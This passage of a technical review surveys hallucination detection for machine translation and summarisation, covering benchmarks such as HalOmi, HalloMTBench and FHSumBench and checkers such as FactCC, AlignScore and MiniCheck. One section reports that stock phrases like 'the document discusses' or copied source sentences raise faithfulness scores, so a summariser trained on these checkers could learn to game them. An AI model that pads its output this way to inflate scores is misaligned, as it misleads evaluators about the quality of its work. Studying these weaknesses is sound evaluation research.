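The attention method was near chance at finding hallucinations in HalOmi, despite its good results in German and reportedly similar patterns for Romanian and Nepali. NLLB-200 puts a lot of attention on the marker at the end of the source sentence, but ignoring the marker didn't help much. A detector that uses a translation model's internals may therefore need to be tested again whenever the model changes.

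For omissions, the best method reversed the source contribution and measured how much the program had used each source token, since a word it hardly used is probably missing from the translation. The scores for omissions were generally lower than those for hallucinations. At the word level, token contributions also worked better than log-probability, and combining the two worked better still.

The number of invented words in a translation doesn't always reflect how much harm they do. One English source mentions a former "Speaker of the House", and the Spanish version translates "House" as "Cámara de Representantes". The annotators marked "de Representantes" as a hallucination, but the detectors missed it, and LaBSE gave the translation 0.96. The added words are true and probably help Spanish readers, so this is a case of explicitation, and the detectors arguably made no mistake. They did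 catch "Hasta luego, amigo" as a translation of "Bye", although the added "amigo" ("friend") is also fairly harmless.

In *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages*, Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues (2024) tested prompted language models and newer sentence vectors on 16 of the HalOmi translation directions. They chose prompts and thresholds using the two German–English directions. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares yes-or-no verdicts with human labels and runs from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than guessing.

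For well-resourced languages, Llama 3 70B beat BLASER-QE by 0.16, and even simple comparisons of sentence vectors usually beat it. For low-resource languages, Claude Sonnet had the highest average, but BLASER-QE's was about the same, though BLASER-QE missed more hallucinations. For translations from Yoruba to Spanish, BLASER-QE and six of the 14 other methods did little better than guessing.

BLASER-QE may do worse here partly because of the threshold, since a cut-off that suits German may be wrong for Yoruba, whereas the ranking scores in HalOmi don't depend on one. The test set is also small. The English-to-Russian portion has seven hallucinations among 148 translations, so finding one more raises recall by 14 points. All of the models tested now have much stronger successors, but the results illustrate how a model can do well on average across languages and still do poorly on Yoruba.

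### Hallucinations produced by language models

Leading language models now hallucinate on almost no sentences in the older collections. HalluciGen, a 2024 shared task, has 400 examples in English, German and French involving models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3. Wu and colleagues point out that its developers obtained the examples partly by instructing models to produce them, so the examples may not resemble the errors models make unprompted.

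For their own collection, HalloMTBench, Wu and colleagues had four commercial models translate about four million English texts into 11 languages. Three judge models checked the results, and linguists reviewed every translation that at least two of the judges flagged. The linguists confirmed 5,435 hallucinations among roughly 16 million translations, or about one in 3,000. The true rate is probably higher, because the linguists never saw hallucinations that the judges missed. The rate was highest, about 0.24%, for texts of fewer than 50 characters, and it rose again for long texts.

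If one translation in 3,000 is hallucinated, the detector from the base-rate example would be right about less than 1% of the translations it flags. Detection in well-resourced languages has become harder because better translations contain fewer hallucinations, so a larger share of flags are false alarms.

The errors follow patterns that could help a checker detect them. About 69% of GPT-4o-mini's hallucinations were in the wrong language, while 69% of Qwen3-Max's were extraneous additions. Models often confused related languages or scripts, writing Spanish instead of Portuguese or Chinese instead of Japanese. Translation from English to Portuguese produced 1,025 of the collected hallucinations, while English to Chinese produced only 51.

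When 17 models translated the difficult texts, their hallucination rates ranged from 33% for GPT-4o-mini to 84% for Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small model specialised in translation. These rates are useful only for comparing models, because every text had already caused at least one model to hallucinate.

The panel of judges agreed with the linguists on practically every case of repetition, wrong language and untranslated text, and on 93.7% of extraneous additions. But the test used only translations that the panel had already flagged and the linguists had confirmed, so it can't show how many hallucinations the panel misses or how often it flags a good translation. A fair test would include a random sample of translations that the panel had passed.

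*HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger set of human labels. Professional translators marked the hallucinated words in 350,959 samples across 38 language pairs, roughly 8,000 to 10,000 per pair. Even if only 1% of these contained a hallucination, a typical pair would have about 90, compared with seven in HalOmi's English-to-Russian portion. Researchers can therefore set thresholds for each language pair instead of reusing those set for German.

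### A detector for Sinhala

Most low-resource languages have no such labels. HalOmi doesn't cover Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, so Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) made their own training data in *Fact over Fiction* by corrupting English translations of Sinhala sentences. They swapped names, changed numbers, replaced words with their opposites, exchanged subjects and objects, and had a model rewrite some sentences loosely. They then trained a small model to mark the corrupted words when given both the Sinhala source and the English translation.

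On held-out examples, the detector's area under the ROC curve was 0.97, compared with 0.88 for both LaBSE and log-probability. The comparison isn't quite fair to log-probability, because the scores came from a program that hadn't written the sentences, so they didn't measure a translation program's confidence in its own output.

All the corruptions were edits to the English, so a detector might have learned to spot odd English without using the Sinhala. When the researchers removed the source, the area under the curve fell to 0.51, about the same as guessing. The detector flagged every good translation paired with the wrong source, compared with 4.5% of those paired with the right one. A separate model trained on the English alone reached 0.85, so the corruptions left clues in the English. The full detector clearly uses the source, but it may use those clues as well.

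At its chosen threshold, the detector catches 98% of corrupted sentences and wrongly flags about 5% of good ones. Its precision is 95% on the test set, where half of the sentences are corrupted, but would fall to about 16% if only 1% of translations were hallucinations.

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke also ran the detector on real output from eight translation programs. It flagged 433 of 1,485 translations by OPUS-MT, the most for any program, and 51 of 1,485 (3.4%) by a small version of NLLB-200. Nobody has checked these flags by hand. The detector flags good translations in the test data at a rate higher than 3.4%, so all 51 could be false alarms.

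Some false alarms arise because the training labels often marked a synonym as an error, as when "stated" replaced "said", so the detector learned to treat rewording as a sign of error. Colloquial Sinhala also often leaves out the subject of a sentence. English grammar requires one, so a translator has to add a word such as "he" or "they", and the detector may flag it because nothing in the source corresponds to it.

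## Experiments that alter the source or the output on purpose

The Sinhala detector's developers put the errors in their training data themselves, so they knew which words were wrong. In many other studies, researchers likewise change only one detail in a text and see how a translation program or a checker responds.

Introducing errors on purpose avoids two weaknesses of annotation. Annotators overlook errors, but someone who changes "Vienna" to "Prague" in a correct summary knows exactly where the error is. Annotated summaries also differ in many ways, so when a checker gives a low score to one that contains an error, the score may only reflect clumsy wording. If two summaries differ only in the name of a city, that name must be the reason for any difference in their scores.

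The main drawback of these experiments is that researchers choose the errors, which may not resemble the ones real systems make. A rewrite meant to preserve the meaning may also change it by accident.

### One extra word in the source

In 2018, Agarwal and colleagues made translation programs hallucinate by adding a single token to the source sentence. *Hallucination*, an explanatory page on a personal website, describes the procedure for a German-to-English program:

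1. Translate each test sentence, and keep only those with reasonably good translations.
2. Insert one token (a common word, a rare word or a punctuation mark, for example) at the beginning, in the middle, or at or near the end.
3. Translate the altered sentence, and count a hallucination if the new translation has almost no words in common with the old one.

The program, now long obsolete, hallucinated on 73% of sentences when it always chose the most likely next token, and on 48% when it compared several candidate translations. A small transformer, also long obsolete, hallucinated on about 15%.

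*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) investigated which sentences are most fragile. Its hypothesis was that they are the ones a program has memorised, meaning that it translates them well only because they were in its training data. To measure this, the researchers trained many models on random parts of a German–English collection and calculated

$$\text{mem}(i) = \bar{s}_{\text{with}}(i) - \bar{s}_{\text{without}}(i).$$

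Here $\bar{s}_{\text{with}}(i)$ is the average similarity between the human translation of sentence $i$ and the output of models trained on it, and $\bar{s}_{\text{without}}(i)$ is the same average for models that weren't. A line consisting of "mjam" five times, which the human translator rendered as "gobble", had a value of 0.94, and an ordinary sentence about people having the same brain had a value of 0.

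The researchers then added each of 30 common words to the start of the 100 most memorised sentences and of 100 others chosen at random. At least one of the words caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences but in only one of the others. When they instead measured memorisation by exact matches with the human translation, the counts were much closer, at eight and four.

Counting sentences also makes the programs look more fragile than counting attempts does. The 51 memorised sentences produced 431 hallucinations, only 14% of the 3,000 altered versions. The 73% in the earlier study probably overstates the risk from any one extra word in the same way.

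The kind of word matters too. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) found that a token standing for an unknown word disrupted a Romanian-to-English program far more than a common word did, especially near the start of the sentence. The same change disrupted an Estonian-to-English program much less.

*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* repeated the experiment in 2023 with four multilingual programs and ChatGPT, translating from English into 31 languages. The alterations were misspellings, wrong capital letters and extra words at the start of the source text. Average hallucination rates were below 0.3% even for languages with little training data, and almost zero for those with the most. The fall from 73% overstates the improvement, because the two studies used different alterations and rules for counting hallucinations.

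Unlike the other programs, ChatGPT failed by writing in the wrong language, adding surplus text or declining to translate. Most of these failures disappeared when the researchers repeated the request, so it is uncertain whether the alterations caused them. ChatGPT's output varies between attempts, and some of the unaltered sentences might also have failed on another attempt. To isolate the effect of an alteration on a model like this, researchers need to translate both versions of each sentence several times.

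Training can make a model less likely to hallucinate when the source is altered. *An Empirical Study of Translation Hypothesis Ensembling with Large Language Models* (2023) made similar changes to English sentences and had two related language models, LLaMA and Alpaca, translate them into Czech and Ukrainian. Alpaca, which was trained to follow instructions, hallucinated less often. Agarwal and colleagues reduced hallucinations by adding altered sentences to the training data, but according to *Hallucination*, this helped mainly with the kinds of words and positions used in training.

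### Wrong translations in the training data

*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* also tested whether bad training data causes hallucinations in translations of unaltered sentences. The researchers added 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to 160,000 normal ones, in four patterns, and trained a German-to-English program on each mixture. They read its translations of 21 test sentences.

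| Mismatched pairs in the training data | Translations of the 21 test sentences |
|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations |
| 21,000 sources, each with a different wrong translation | 7 hallucinations |
| 21,000 sources sharing 21 wrong translations | 9 hallucinations, including 8 exact copies of training sentences |
| The 21 test sentences, each with 1,000 different wrong translations | 16 repetitive hallucinations |
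| The 21 test sentences, each with one wrong translation repeated 1,000 times | All 21 wrong translations reproduced |

When 21,000 source sentences in the training data shared 21 wrong translations, the program translated a sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation as one about a football player who had never experienced such a victory. Repeated wrong translations in training data could explain the stock phrases that Guerreiro and colleagues found in German-to-English translations. The same output for several different sources is therefore a useful warning sign, and a program can find it without comparing meanings.

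The patterns were similar but weaker for English-to-German translation. With 21 sentences per test, the exact counts are unreliable, but the contrast between copied and repetitive output is large. BLEU, a standard score for word overlap with human translations, hardly changed on a separate set of ordinary sentences (33.3 to 34.0, compared with 33.7 for the clean data), so a program can evidently develop a serious fault without visibly changing its average quality.

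### Training checkers on artificial errors

Labelling summaries by hand is slow, so Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, wrote rules that produced about a million labelled examples. They used these to train FactCC, an early checker.

The rules start with a sentence from a news article. That sentence counts as consistent with the article, and so does a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back. To make inconsistent examples, the rules swap a name, number or pronoun, or add or remove "not". They also duplicate or delete random words so the checker learns to tolerate clumsy writing.

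On 503 sentences from real summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, FactCC had a balanced accuracy of 74%. The same underlying model reached only about 52% when trained on general entailment or fact-checking data. With a version that highlights the relevant passages and the suspected error, human annotators worked 21% faster and their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.16 to 0.25, although some of the extra agreement may be because they followed the same highlights.

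Swapping can't produce an extrinsic hallucination, because every replacement name or number comes from the same article. Some swaps are also so absurd that a checker could learn to reject them without reading the article, such as one that turned the football coach Guy Luzon into "Charlton coach Bordeaux". Most of FactCC's own mistakes involved common-sense errors in summaries, which are easy for people to spot but hard to produce with rules.

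*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) classified artificial and real errors by hand to see whether they were alike. In BART's summaries of BBC articles, 60% of the errors were extrinsic. In summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, most errors came from compressing or merging sentences. For example, one summary said two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. Swapping names to create artificial errors rarely produces a mistake like this.

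They then trained several checkers on rule-based errors like FactCC's, on a paraphrasing program's low-ranked outputs, or on summaries that people had labelled. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the best checker for each type of training data.

| Training data | New artificial errors | Real CNN and Daily Mail summaries | Real BBC summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50,000 rule-based examples | Over 90% | 76.7% | 53.6% |
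| About 40,000 paraphrases | Over 90% | 72.1% | 54.2% |
| 2,000 human-labelled BBC summaries | Not tested | 55.9% | 78.7% |

A score above 90% on artificial errors is therefore weak evidence of performance on real ones. The human labels worked much better on BBC summaries despite being far fewer, but this advantage didn't carry over to the other collection. The 78.7% figure may also be somewhat high. The labelled collection has five summaries of each article, so the same articles may appear in both the training and test sets.

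A similar problem affected a 2021 detector that learned from text in which a program had replaced correct words with hallucinated ones. *Unsupervised Token-level Hallucination Detection from Summary Generation By-products* (Marfurt and Henderson, 2022) tested it on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, although its training data came from the BBC collection. On one set of summaries, its best F1 score was 0.17, compared with 0.19 for a simple rule that checks whether the summary's words appear in the article. On a second set, chosen to contain more hallucinations, the detector scored 0.40 and the rule 0.39. None of the methods in the study found many intrinsic hallucinations.

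Later researchers tried to make the errors more realistic. *CLIFF* (2021) hides part of a correct summary and has a language model fill the gap. In one case, an owl "found emaciated in Flintshire" became an owl found dead in London. Unlike swapping, this method can bring in outside information. In *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025), a language model rewrites a sentence to contain a chosen type of error, such as a wrong predicate or a false link between events. The types largely match those in the FRANK study, so the errors should at least be more varied. Only tests on unplanned errors can show whether they are as subtle as a good summariser's own mistakes.

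### Small edits as tests

Artificial errors are also useful for testing a checker that wasn't trained on them. *GO FIGURE* (2020) lists conditions that a measure of faithfulness should meet. One is sensitivity, meaning the score should fall as researchers insert more errors. This should also hold across different kinds of error and text.

SummEdits, a 2023 benchmark by Philippe Laban and colleagues, combines artificial edits with human labels. An annotator first confirms that a summary is faithful. A language model then writes many slightly edited versions, and the annotator labels each one as faithful or unfaithful, discarding borderline cases. The annotator only has to assess a small change, so labeling is quick and agreement between annotators is high. Some edited summaries are faithful, so a checker can't succeed by treating every edit as an error. GPT-4, the best model at the time, scored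 about eight points below estimated human performance.

For translation, Chantal Amrhein and Rico Sennrich reported in 2022 that COMET wasn't sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. They used COMET to choose among many candidate translations of each sentence, which exposes errors the metric fails to penalise. Extra training on artificial errors didn't fully solve the problem. Their finding fits the later English-to-Spanish system that scored high on COMET despite getting most of the difficult names wrong.

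A good checker's score should rise when errors in a summary are corrected and stay about the same when the summary is reworded without changing its meaning. To test this, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, used unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had GPT-4 reword the summaries.

Scores from QuestEval and the trained version of SummaC hardly changed when summaries were corrected. MiniCheck and UniEval, another trained checker, often gave lower scores when a rewording used a negative, such as "did not realize" in place of "mistakenly believed". GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, was the most reliable. It consistently rated the corrected summaries higher, and rewording had little effect on its ratings.

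The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had a different weakness, which was that it occasionally relied on its prior knowledge instead of the source. The researchers found this by comparing its scores on Wikipedia articles with its scores on versions rewritten to support a false claim. With the real articles, it scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases. With the rewritten articles, where the unsupported summary was factually true, this rose to about 3%.

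### Raising a score with empty phrases

Ramprasad and Wallace also looked for word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries, and chose the phrase "the document discusses". This incomplete sentence alone scored on average over 0.2 points higher than the real summaries on SummaC's trained version, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding a fixed phrase to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its errors did. GPT-4o-mini was hardly affected.

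In one of the more extreme examples, AlignScore gave 0.33 to a sentence about the release date of the PlayStation 4. Adding a sentence stating that the summary entails the information in the document raised the score to 0.76. Averaging the two sentences' scores can't fully explain the increase, because the added sentence would have to score 1.19 and the maximum is 1. The addition must have changed how AlignScore scored the original sentence.

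Few people would add such a phrase to a summary on purpose, but developers who train a summariser to score well on one of these checkers could end up rewarding stock phrases as well as faithful writing. A ranking based on such a checker could also favour a model that habitually begins its summaries with "The document discusses".

### Rewording summaries of long documents

In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) ran similar tests on summaries of science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and computer science papers. GPT-4o altered each summary in seven ways that should preserve its faithfulness, such as simplifying it, replacing words with synonyms or adding a sentence from the source. None of the six measures gave stable scores throughout. The larger version of MiniCheck changed least,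 but its scores still shifted when negatives were reworded, especially in legal summaries. AlignScore dropped sharply when GPT-4o paraphrased or shortened the legal summaries.

Most of the measures can't process a long document at once, so the researchers gave them the source passages most similar to each summary sentence. Adding two neighbouring sentences on each side of these passages raised AlignScore's average for the original legal summaries from 0.36 to 0.64, and MiniCheck's from 0.47 to 0.60. Wider passages probably help, but nobody labelled these summaries by hand, so the scores may have risen only because the measures became more lenient.

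The scores for the stories are more worrying. Experts wrote those summaries, yet MiniCheck's average score was only 0.19 even with the wider passages. Unless most of the experts' sentences contained mistakes, MiniCheck must have given low scores to many faithful ones. General statements seem to be part of the problem. In the stories and judgments, summary sentences that resembled many parts of the source tended to score lower, perhaps because no single passage was enough to support them. The pattern was often reversed for the computer science papers, possibly because several papers made the same claim.

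### Why copying always passes

Every sentence entails itself, so copying from the source can raise a score without removing any errors. If two of a summary's three sentences are supported, its average score is 0.67, and adding a copied sentence raises it to 0.75. When Ramprasad and Wallace added random source sentences to unfaithful summaries, most of the measures rose at least as much as they did after a real correction.

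Using the lowest sentence score instead of the average prevents this, since an extra sentence can never raise the minimum. But a summary that copies only one minor sentence still gets full marks, so a support score (the share of claims that the source supports) needs a coverage score beside it:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{important points included}}{\text{all important points in the source}}$$

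Suppose the important points in the invented bank article are that Danube Bank will buy Alpine Credit and that regulators will rule on the purchase in June. A summary that copies only the sentence about the regulators has a support score of 1 and a coverage score of 0.5, because it omits one point but adds nothing unsupported. If it also says that the bank will buy Baltic Trust, support falls to 0.5 and coverage stays the same.

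If a translation program leaves a sentence untranslated, the output and the source entail each other, and their LaBSE similarity is 1. Testing entailment in both directions catches omissions but not this failure, so a checker also has to identify the language of the output.

*Information Satisfaction* (2026) includes coverage among its five tests for summary measures. One test rebuilds a summary one sentence at a time, and the score should rise with each addition. A score that measures only support fails this test on a faithful summary because it reaches its maximum with the first sentence. Two other tests lengthen or shorten the summary without changing its content, which should leave the score unchanged. Another adds sentences from unrelated documents, which should lower the score.

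The remaining test is to rewrite the summary for a different audience. The score should fall if the measure accounts for the original readers. An investor reading about Danube Bank may care most about the regulators' decision, while an employee of Alpine Credit may care most about who will run the company. A checker can determine from the source alone whether a claim has support, but it can't measure coverage until someone decides which points are important.

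## Source checks compared with checks against outside evidence

Researchers can test whether a source makes errors easier to find by hiding it from the checker. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a test on *HaluEval* (2023), a benchmark of summaries, answers to questions and chatbot replies. Each item comes with a text that should support it, and a language model wrote the false versions. The table gives the F1 scores of a small trained detector.

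| Item | With the supporting text | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Answers to questions | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Chatbot replies | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Without the document, the detector could do little more than guess about summaries, since flagging every item in a balanced collection already scores 0.67. This is almost true by definition, because nobody can judge faithfulness to a text they haven't seen. More surprisingly, the detector scored 0.96 on answers without the passage, as high as it scored on summaries with the document. The paper attributes this to the implausible names or numbers in many false answers, which a detector can recognise from the question and answer alone.

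### Conflicting results on the same benchmark

The summaries in this benchmark were very hard for other checkers to judge. ChatGPT, the strongest model in the original tests, was right on 58.5% of them, and guessing would get about 50%. It missed 3,868 hallucinated summaries. If it judged all 10,000 summaries in the collection, those misses make up about 93% of its mistakes, which means it accepted most summaries, hallucinated or not.

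About 80% of the missed summaries belonged to a category that *HaluEval* describes as factually correct but in conflict with the context. A source-only check has to reject such statements, but a model that recognises them as true may accept them.

*Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) reports that HHEM, the detector behind Vectara's ranking, did well on the answers but reached only 55.8% on the summaries. The best method in that comparison reached 65.3%. The paper attributes the difficulty to hallucinations that take up only a small part of a long summary.

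Small classifiers have nearly solved this task, but they may have done so by learning how the false versions were written instead of how to compare texts. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation* (2024), classifiers that use token probabilities from a separate language model scored above 98% on summaries and above 95% on answers after training on a tenth of the data. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) warns that the false versions tend to share more words with the source than the faithful ones do. For answers and chatbot replies, high overlap was a sign of hallucination, the reverse of what one would expect from real errors.

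The order of difficulty therefore depends on the checker, and the benchmark can't settle whether summaries are easier to check than answers.

### Fewer errors, but not easier ones

Errors that models make on their own are better evidence. In *RefChecker*, Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024) collected 2,100 responses from seven language models in three settings. In the first, the models answered questions from memory. In the second, they received web search results, some of them irrelevant. In the third, they received an accurate document to summarise, answer questions about or extract information from. People labelled about 11,000 claims from the responses as supported, contradicted or neither.

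| | From memory | Web pages supplied | Accurate document supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted claims | 25% | 13% | 6% |
| GPT-4's accuracy as checker | 67.5% | 76.7% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4's macro-F1 | 66.1 | 55.5 | 57.8 |
| AlignScore's accuracy | 73.4% | 78.9% | 84.3% |
| AlignScore's macro-F1 | 70.3 | 50.4 | 57.7 |

When a model had a document to work from, the checkers' accuracy rose but their macro-F1, which weights all three labels equally, fell. Accuracy rose largely because more of the model's claims were supported, and "supported" is the easiest verdict to get right. So supplying a document made errors much rarer, but the checkers were no better at recognising the ones that remained.

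The comparison leaves out the main difficulty of checking free-standing claims, which is finding the evidence, so it counts less than it seems to against the idea that a source makes detection easier. For answers from memory, Hu and colleagues gave the checkers a Wikipedia paragraph that annotators had already matched to the question. The checkers therefore had a reference text in all three settings and never had to search for one. The paragraphs were also short, while the web pages could run to thousands of tokens. The experiment does show that judging whether a text supports a claim is hard even after someone has found the evidence.

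Fact-checking against outside evidence has to start with a search. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a system entered in the SHROOM series of competitions on hallucination detection. The system sends either the question or queries based on the answer's claims to a search engine, then checks the answer against the results. Searching with the question alone assumes that the results will contain everything needed to answer it. Even if they do, they may not cover other claims in the answer.

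Language models still do poorly at finding errors in real conversations when they have no source to check against, according to *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025). Showing them the previous exchange made most of them slightly worse. This shows that extra text can distract a checker, but not that a source would be unhelpful, since an earlier exchange isn't evidence for a later answer.

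Summaries also appear harder to check than answers when the detector does not compare them with the source. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on the output of four small language models. The detectors rely on the model's stated confidence, differences between repeated outputs, token probabilities or internal activity. The average area under the ROC curve for each type of detector was between 54 and 61 (out of 100) for summaries and between 62 and 70 for question answering.

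Every type of detector did worse on summaries for every model. The test used only BBC summaries, and the labels came from GPT-4o-mini, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that errors in summaries are not inherently easy to spot, and that any advantage in detecting them must come from comparing the summaries with their source.

### Telling true additions from false ones

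If a summary adds a true statement that isn't in the source, a source check flags it but a truth check doesn't. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces FHSumBench, a benchmark for testing whether language models can tell true additions from false ones.

They started with news summaries that earlier annotators had checked and added a short description of a person, place or organisation to some of them. After "Belfast", for example, they might add "a city of the United Kingdom", which is true but not in the article, or "a city in America", which is false. The true descriptions came from Wikidata, and the false ones described something unrelated, chosen at random. The benchmark has 1,336 summaries, of which 501 have a true addition, 410 a false one and 425 none.

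The judge had to say whether each summary was faithful to the article and whether it was true. The table shows how often GPT-4o put each kind of summary in the right category.

| | Plain instructions | Step-by-step reasoning | Evidence from article and knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|
| True addition | 41% | 22% | 44% |
| False addition | 95% | 94% | 83% |
| No addition | 51% | 73% | 65% |
| Published F1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

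The published averages for GPT-4o with plain instructions make it look worse than it was compared with random guessing. They evidently include a zero for summaries that are faithful but false, a combination that the two yes-or-no verdicts allow but no summary in the benchmark has. The average for guessing leaves this category out. Over the three categories that exist, GPT-4o's average recall was 0.62, against 0.32 for guessing.

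The retrieval method in the last column works in stages:

1. Split the summary into claims.
2. Find the most relevant passage in the article for each claim, and judge whether it supports the claim.
3. Identify what information is still missing.
4. Search the knowledge base for it, and judge whether the claim is true.

With retrieval, the average of the three percentages rose only from 62% to 64%, because GPT-4o got worse at recognising false additions. The improvement looks larger on the published scale, where the score rose from 0.46 to 0.50. The outside evidence also wasn't independent of GPT-4o. Wikidata had entries for only about 36% of the names in the summaries, so Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o write the descriptions in the knowledge base. In a sample of 50 descriptions, 94% were accurate.

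To see why true additions were so hard, the researchers read 30 of GPT-4o's mistakes on them. In 19 cases, it had labeled the summary free of hallucinations, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it treated the added description as part of the article. One summary described Scotland as a "home nation of the United Kingdom". In its reasoning, GPT-4o described the phrase as factual but irrelevant to the study in the article, then labeled the summary faithful. With plain instructions, it had made the opposite mistake and labeled the same summary both unfaithful and untrue.

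Larger models weren't reliably better. With plain instructions, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 detected 41% of the true additions and the 72-billion version only 18%. A larger model has learned more facts in training, which may make it more likely to accept a true statement without checking that it appears in the source.

All of these models are now several generations old. The additions are also simpler than real ones, since each is a short description next to a name, and the false descriptions are often absurd. GPT-4o's 95% on false additions therefore probably overstates how well it would detect real ones. Its 51% on summaries with no addition may understate its accuracy, because for part of the benchmark the researchers prepared the originals by deleting only the false additions that annotators had found. As described, this step would leave any true additions in place, so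 a careful judge should have flagged some of the summaries that were supposed to have none.

### How often unsupported additions are true

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2022), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, counted true and false additions in real model output. They labelled all 2,838 named entities, including dates and numbers, in 800 one-sentence BART summaries of BBC articles.

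One article quoted a "Mr Juncker" on the distribution of asylum seekers among EU countries. BART's summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The article doesn't give his first name or his job, but both are correct, and a reader who doesn't follow European politics needs them.

| Label | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Added and true | 441 | 15.5% |
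| Added and false | 421 | 14.8% |
| Misrepresents the article | 55 | 1.9% |

Slightly more than half of the additions were true. Maynez and colleagues found a much lower share, about one in nine for their best program, but they counted whole summaries, and BART was also a better summariser. The figure for additions may be a little too low, because the annotators labelled an addition false when they found nothing online to prove or disprove it.

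However, labelling only entities misses some false statements. One of the paper's examples of true additions is a summary that says "Oscar-winning actress Keira Knightley" married the "British musician" James Righton in France. The article mentioned Provence but didn't name the country or give Righton's nationality. Both added details are correct, but Knightley had not won an Oscar.

If the articles are accurate, we can use these counts to calculate how well a perfect source check would detect false entities. It would flag the 862 additions and the 55 misrepresentations, 917 entities in total. If all the misrepresentations are false, 476 of the flagged entities are false and 441 are true, a precision of 52%. The check would catch every false entity (100% recall), because anything the article supports is true.

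### Comparing probabilities with and without the source

Cao and colleagues also built a detector to separate the true additions from the false ones. It hides an entity and measures how predictable it is, first from the rest of the summary and then from the summary and the article together. For an entity $e$ made up of tokens $e_1, \dots, e_m$, with $c$ as the rest of the summary and $S$ as the source, the two probabilities are

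$$p_{\text{prior}}(e) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(e_t \mid e_{1}, \dots, e_{t-1}, c)$$

$$p_{\text{post}}(e) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P'(e_t \mid e_{1}, \dots, e_{t-1}, c, S).$$

$P$ comes from a general language model and $P'$ from one trained to fill gaps in summaries using the articles. Suppose a name has two tokens. If $P$ gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the prior is 0.30, and if $P'$ gives them 0.9 and 0.8, the posterior is 0.72. The article has made the name much more likely, even if the name doesn't appear in it. For an invented name, both values should stay near zero. In one summary, BART placed the 2014 Sydney siege at "the Waverley cafe". It happened at the Lindt Cafe, and nothing in the article would lead a model to give "Waverley" a high probability.

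The detector also uses a feature for whether the entity appears in the article. It then finds the 30 labelled entities with the most similar feature values and uses their labels to classify the new entity. One version predicts whether the article supports the entity, and another predicts whether the entity is true.

Because both versions judge the same entities, this is one of the few direct comparisons between checking support and checking truth.

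| | Support | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the commoner label (approximate accuracy) | 69% | 85% |
| Searching the article for the entity | 92.9% | 81.3% |
| The detector | 92.9% | 91.0% |
| The detector's macro-F1 | 91.7 | 81.8 |

Whether the article supported an entity was easier to judge than whether the entity was true. A plain text search judged support as well as the trained detector did, but it judged truth less accurately than calling everything true, which would have scored 85%. The detector scored 91% on truth, only six points higher. The test also made support look easier to judge than it is, because the researchers left out entities that misrepresent the article, such as a number from the article attached to the wrong event. A text search would have passed many of those.

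The truth detector was less accurate, at 78.5%, on labels adapted from Maynez and colleagues' study. Those labels were noisier because each entity was given the label of its whole summary. The method also depends on facts the models learned in training. If a new Commission president took office after training, the detector would likely give the correct name a low probability and classify it as false.

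When the researchers used the detector to discourage false entities in training, the share of true entities rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, while the share of entities absent from the article fell from 42% to 37%. They measured the rise with the same detector, so part of it may come from the model learning to produce entities the detector accepts. Two separate faithfulness measures improved only modestly.

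### Human writers under a source-only check

Penalising true additions can change which of two writers looks more reliable. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Four automatic methods split each summary into claims and used GPT-5.4 to judge them. The table gives the average share of claims that passed when the source was the only evidence.

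| Texts | Human summaries | Average of five models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese novels | 0.843 | 0.780 | +0.063 |
| Science papers, for general readers | 0.689 | 0.741 | −0.052 |
| Sets of news articles | 0.816 | 0.751 | +0.065 |
| Recorded research talks | 0.798 | 0.734 | +0.064 |
| EU legislation | 0.850 | 0.787 | +0.063 |

The human writers scored higher than the models on every collection except the science papers, where all five models beat them. When Liu and colleagues let the checkers use web pages as well as the source, the models lost this lead, and the human score rose to about its level on the other four collections. The human "summaries" of science papers are news articles, whose writers often explain background that the paper leaves out. For example, a paper on a protein may omit what the protein does because its intended readers already know.

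The models' instructions may explain some of the pattern. For four of the collections, the researchers told the models not to add anything that wasn't in the source. For the science papers, they asked for plain explanations, brief definitions and analogies. The models still kept closer to the papers than the journalists did, which raises their scores on a source-only check.

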